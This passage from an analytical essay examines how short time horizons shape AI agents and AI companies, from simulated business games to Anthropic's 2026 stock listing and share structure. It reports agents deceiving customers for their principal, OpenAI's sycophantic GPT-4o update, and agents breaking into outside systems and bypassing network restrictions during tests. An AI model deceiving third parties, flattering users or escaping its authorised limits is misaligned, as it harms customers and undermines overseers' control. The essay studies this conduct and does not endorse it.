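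If cheating a customer has no later consequences in the simulation, keeping the refund raises the final balance at any discount rate, which is a simpler explanation than a short horizon. The phrase about doing whatever it takes may also have encouraged dishonesty, regardless of the deadline. The runs are good evidence that an agent can pursue its principal's goal at the expense of customers and suppliers. To show that the principal's horizon was responsible, researchers would need runs that changed only the date, or that kept the date and told the agent the business would then pass to a new owner who would pay for its reputation.

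### From simulated games to deployed agents

All these agents dealt with invented money and simulated or scripted partners. That is less of a weakness than it would be in an experiment on people, because a deployed buying agent doesn't keep the money it saves its employer either. The greater difference is that the prompt in the gossip game gives the agent the payoffs, the discount factor and the fact that others will hear about each decision, while the castings agent would have to work out for itself that the supplier had turned away other customers, that goodwill was worth $100,000 a year, and that switching to a cheaper offer would break a promise.

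The games are also much shorter than a business relationship. An agent that makes four decisions in quick succession has little chance to lose track of its instructions, but one that exchanges thousands of messages over a year might give more weight to a manager's latest request than to a discount rate it was given months earlier. Rios-Sialer and colleagues likewise leave open whether a model's sense of time shifts over a long exchange.

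Companies replace their models quickly, so results for particular models soon lose practical value. The eight models in the gossip experiment all date from 2024 or 2025. The two studies with newer models are not replications of the finding that a stated discount factor changes how an agent treats others. The deadline test included GPT-5.4 but had no third party, and Abels and colleagues used 2026 models in games with a partner but didn't isolate the effect of the horizon.

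A more useful version of the gossip game would reduce the benefit of a gift from 5 to 1.25, which raises the threshold to 0.8. An agent acting for a company that discounts at 50% should then refuse to give, while one acting for a company that discounts at 5% should be willing to. The experiment could also give one agent two principals: a company whose policy sets the discount factor at 0.95, and a manager who asks for the best possible result this quarter. None of the experiments described here set up this conflict, which is the one the castings supplier has to worry about.

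## What AI companies have done under competitive and stock-market pressure

In the experiments, researchers wrote the agent's horizon into its prompt. AI companies shape it in training, usually without specifying a horizon, while rivals and investors press them for results. The evidence about them is a handful of cases with no comparison group. A case can show that a short-term measure changed an agent's conduct at least once, but not how often this happens or what the company would have done under less pressure.

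### A model trained on quick approval

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, that made it flatter users and agree with them too readily. Three days later the company began to withdraw the update. In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

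OpenAI's second post, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), described the mechanism. The company trains its models partly by reinforcement learning, in which a scoring system rates a model's answers and training makes highly rated kinds of answer more common. The update added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI wrote that it believed this had weakened the influence of the main score, which had been holding flattery in check. The automated test results had looked good, and users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt something was slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway.

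Users click to rate an answer within seconds of reading it, so their clicks record whether they liked the advice, not whether it still looked sensible a month later. Training on clicks alone would therefore give later consequences no weight, even if every manager at OpenAI were patient.

This case is the clearest known example of a company's short-run measure affecting an agent's conduct, because OpenAI traced the link itself. It is much weaker evidence about pressure from rivals or investors, since OpenAI described a mistake in combining scores rather than a decision to sacrifice the future. OpenAI corrected the mistake quickly because users could see the flattery. A buying agent's faults would be harder to see. If its developer trained it on purchasing managers' ratings, the manager would see the saving the same afternoon, but the castings supplier would not rate the agent.

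### A pledge withdrawn

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. The pledge had appeared in earlier versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safety measures it will take as its models become more capable. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic reasoned that stopping alone would not make the world safer if less careful developers carried on.

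The new condition resembles the race model with public capabilities, in which a leader can take more care when its lead is larger. But a perfectly patient company could have made the same change. If a pause by one developer hardly reduces the danger and makes that developer lose its place in the market, pausing is a bad choice at any discount rate. The case is therefore better evidence that competition affects what AI companies are willing to promise than that it makes them discount the future more.

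Anthropic could rewrite the policy on its own, so the pledge held only as long as the company wanted to keep it. McCallum made the same point about governments and their central banks. People who had joined or supported Anthropic because of the pledge could not hold the company to the old version. To its credit, Anthropic changed the rule openly, which gives others more chance to adjust than a breach discovered afterwards.

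### Pauses that cost time

Both companies did pause some work later in 2026, after their agents had broken into other organisations' systems. In July, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. Axios reported on 18 August that OpenAI had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models meant for release. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), its largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold until 28 August. Anthropic, whose models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests, said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

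On 20 September an OpenAI agent in training bypassed a network restriction and sent queries to an outside chatbot. The Press Trust of India reported that OpenAI stopped that run and said it would pause all other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer. A few days later Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, an update to its flagship model. In internal tests the model had not reliably stayed within its authorisation.

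These decisions caused delays, and the shelved release probably cost revenue, but even an impatient company could make them. Suppose a pause costs $400 million and cuts the chance of a $5 billion loss from fines and cancelled contracts by 10 percentage points, an expected saving of $500 million. If the loss would come in a year, a company that discounts at 10% a year values the saving at about $455 million and pauses, while one that discounts at 47% values it at about $340 million and does not. If the loss would come within a month, even the second company values the saving at about $484 million, so both pause.

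In the autumn of 2026, penalties could have come quickly. Axios reported that Senator Josh Hawley had opened an inquiry into OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. An official at the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection and competition regulator, confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers. An agent with an uncorrected fault might also have broken into another company the following week.

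The shelved release is somewhat better evidence of patience, because OpenAI acted on its own tests before any customer had used the model. But releasing a model that had failed those tests would have been hard to defend to investigators already questioning the company. Concern for the long run and fear of immediate penalties were both reasons to stop, and OpenAI may well have felt both. A pause would be much stronger evidence of patience if the company had no recent incident, was not under investigation and had a rival about to overtake it.

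### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic became directly subject to stock-market pressure on 19 November 2026, when its shares began trading in the largest public offering ever. The company ended the day worth $1.75 trillion, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup*. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the company expects to keep about $117 billion from the offering and a concurrent private share sale.

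Anthropic set out its purpose in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the preliminary prospectus it filed in October. As a public benefit corporation under Delaware law, it has to balance its shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by its conduct, and its stated public benefit of responsibly developing and maintaining advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit.

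Anthropic warned investors that this purpose could lead it to delay or abandon opportunities even if near-term shareholder value suffered, according to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*. In a September draft, it had allowed for decisions that conflict with "short, medium or long-term financial interests", quoted in The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*.

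The mention of long-term interests is important because it means Anthropic reserves the right to give up profit altogether for other people's benefit, whereas a patient company gives up profit now to earn more later. This right concerns whose interests count rather than how heavily the company discounts the future. A supplier could benefit from either attitude, since a broken promise affects it materially, but a duty to balance several interests leaves directors much discretion.

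The Irish Times' *AI firm Anthropic begins countdown to IPO with prospectus filing* (2026) reports that the founders also passed on advice they had received: "Never let your company be worth a dollar more than it is actually worth." Following this advice would protect investors from overpaying, but it wouldn't prevent managerial myopia, which arises in Stein's model even though investors value the company correctly.

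### The founders' votes and the trust

Anthropic's five classes of shares separate votes from profits:

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders and others | One per share, together 49.9% of the general vote | Yes |
| F (one share) | A company owned by the seven founders | 50.1% of the general vote | None |
| T (one share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects a majority of directors | None |
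| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters only | None |
| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires them | Same as A |

The founders' share of the votes is enough to decide the general vote, which elects three of the seven directors. Each founder has one vote on how to use that share. If they can't reach a majority, the share's votes generally follow the split among Class A holders (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*).

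The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects the other four directors, although one of those seats needs additional approval. Its trustees choose their fellow trustees and successors, and serve renewable one-year terms. Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve, is a trustee. The trust has no authority over daily management or strategy, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*. It cannot dismiss the chief executive directly, but it can replace the directors who have that power.

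The trustees are meant to have no financial interest in Anthropic. They gain nothing from a quarter of high revenue, which removes one reason for impatience, but they also lose no money if the company damages its reputation. The formula for a manager's effective discount rate compares her share of the gain with her share of the loss, so it gives no result for the trustees, who have neither. Their patience depends on how they understand the company's mission.

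A supermajority of stockholders can override the trust, and the listing changed who the stockholders are. In the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), the trust's designers described this check and said the required supermajority would increase as Anthropic's technology became more powerful. An early critique, *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, objected that Anthropic hadn't shown that the trust could do anything stockholders disliked. In June, Fortune (2026) still wrote that a supermajority of investors could end the arrangement.

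*Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), which draws on the October prospectus, concludes that the founders and employees can overrule the trust if they act together. Outside investors thus seem to have lost much of the power to override it, while insiders have gained some. This lengthens the company's horizon only if insiders are more patient than outside investors, and employees who want to sell shares to buy a house may not be. Needing employees' support makes an override harder for the founders, which was the role of k in the earlier analysis of delegation, but it wouldn't stop a decision that enriched both groups.

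Lichtenberg notes that the founders could give away 98% of their shares and still keep a say over the controlling vote. The arrangement starts to lapse once fewer than three eligible founders have remained for 90 days. The company takes back the founders' share 450 days after that, according to Libnanews' *Anthropic*. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that directors will then serve staggered three-year terms, a traditional defence against hostile takeovers. The trust will keep its power to choose directors if its own share is still in place.

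### Objections from investors and from safety researchers

Michael Hiltzik's Los Angeles Times column *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) complained that Anthropic's public shareholders will have no voice and must trust seven founders to do the right thing. Anthropic declined to comment, citing rules on what companies may say before a listing.

Some safety researchers think the founders have already conceded too much to commerce. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September, accused the company and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reports that he joined more than 100 protesters outside Anthropic's headquarters on the day of the listing. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told Nolan that Anthropic does not speak for the AI safety community. Anthropic's spokesperson replied that the company wants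 to create "a race to the top on safety" and remains true to its vision.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised on the first day of trading to pace both training and deployment, taking "as long as is necessary" to be confident that the systems are safe. Mowshowitz read the prospectus as a weaker commitment, under which Anthropic will accept outside evaluators even if its rivals do not, but will otherwise slow down only if the whole industry does. It also expects to lose to its rivals unless its models can help build their successors. If the company believes this, no voting structure can remove the hazard rate it faces from competition.

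### What the votes leave out

The founders' votes directly reduce only one of the pressures behind Stein's π (the fraction of a manager's shares that she sells), the threat of a takeover. That threat has almost disappeared, because a bidder who bought every Class A share would still have only 49.9% of the general vote. But the founders can still sell shares, and the company may still need money.

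The founders' sales have been small so far. The share counts in Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* add up to about 1.7 billion for the seven founders, worth $141 billion at the offer price of $83. Existing shareholders sold about $2 billion of stock in the offering. Even if all of it had belonged to the founders, they would have sold only about 1.4% of their holdings, which is π in Stein's model. With the other values in the model's main example, a π of 1.4% raises a manager's hurdle rate from 10% to about 15%.

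Each founder has also pledged to give away 80% of their equity, which could matter more. Suppose they give away the same fraction of their remaining shares each year for ten years, about 15%, and the charities sell at once. If the founders want their gifts to be worth as much as possible, their hurdle rate is about 29% under the formula for a manager who keeps selling. They have the same reason to care about next year's share price as they would if they were selling the shares to spend the money on themselves. If the charities intend to hold the shares for decades, the pressure largely disappears.

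Anthropic's own need for capital was a larger source of pressure. The new shares made up nearly 7% of the company at its first-day value, and a π of that size implies a hurdle rate of about 34%. This pressure is strongest in the months before a sale. Anthropic filed its first confidential papers on 1 June, so it was preparing to sell when it paused some training environments in August. This is slight evidence of the company's patience, though the pause may not have reduced the revenue that investors were watching.

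Anthropic may have to raise more money. Phillips (2026), in *Anthropic is public, now comes the hard part*, puts its spending commitments at roughly $900 billion, about half of it due before the end of 2030, and its cash and short-term investments at some $200 billion. The remaining $250 billion or so due by then must come from its business, lenders or investors. At the first-day value, selling another $100 billion of shares would give the buyers about 5% of the company. At a value of $1 trillion, the same sale would give them about 9%. Nolan says the value had slipped towards that level by 28 November.

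Suppliers can also pressure Anthropic without votes. Amazon and Google together own about 28% of the company in non-voting shares, and suppliers' contracts determine when Anthropic can draw on promised financing and what happens if it doesn't pay its rent. Zinner points out that having these rights doesn't show that any supplier has used them as leverage. The rights still give Anthropic a reason to keep cash coming in, much as loan conditions did for the private companies in the survey of finance executives.

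All these hurdle rates are based on investors treating 20 cents of each unexpected dollar of earnings as permanent. For a company as young as Anthropic, the proportion is probably much lower. Most of its $23 billion loss in the third quarter came from a non-cash accounting charge, so the loss was a poor guide to future earnings. Revenue growth is more informative. Mowshowitz described growth of 45% in three months as disappointing, and prediction markets lowered their estimate of Anthropic's value by about 4% after the news. A manager who wanted to impress investors would therefore try to raise revenue, perhaps by releasing a model a few weeks early, rather than cut costs. Anthropic will have to report every quarter unless the SEC relaxes its rules.

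The evidence that extra votes for founders help companies in the long run is suggestive at best. Lichtenberg cites the finance professor Jay Ritter, who found that technology companies that listed since 1980 with more than one class of shares beat comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years. Companies with a single class trailed theirs by 2.4 points. But founders of unusually promising companies can more easily demand extra votes, so the votes may not explain the difference.

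### OpenAI and the companies that deploy the agents

OpenAI was slower to list. In June, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) said OpenAI's prospectus would probably be public by the time Anthropic priced its IPO. At the end of September, Reuters cited a Bloomberg report that OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. OpenAI had not listed by 28 October, when the Los Angeles Times named SpaceX's June offering as the most recent of comparable size.

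A company that is raising money has a reason to care about its valuation even if its shares aren't publicly traded. The prospect of a listing could also weaken OpenAI's governance. A critic interviewed by Fortune said that if OpenAI's structure made it hard to list at a reasonable valuation, he wouldn't be surprised to see the company ask state attorneys general to modify their October 2025 agreement on that structure.

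None of this determines how patient the thousands of companies that use these developers' models are. Anthropic could have perfectly patient founders and still sell an agent to a manufacturer whose purchasing manager needs savings by the end of March. It could train the agent to refuse to break promises, but the manufacturer pays Anthropic and the castings supplier doesn't, which gives Anthropic a reason to be careful about doing so. Its five largest customers provided a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, about $1.7 billion each on average.
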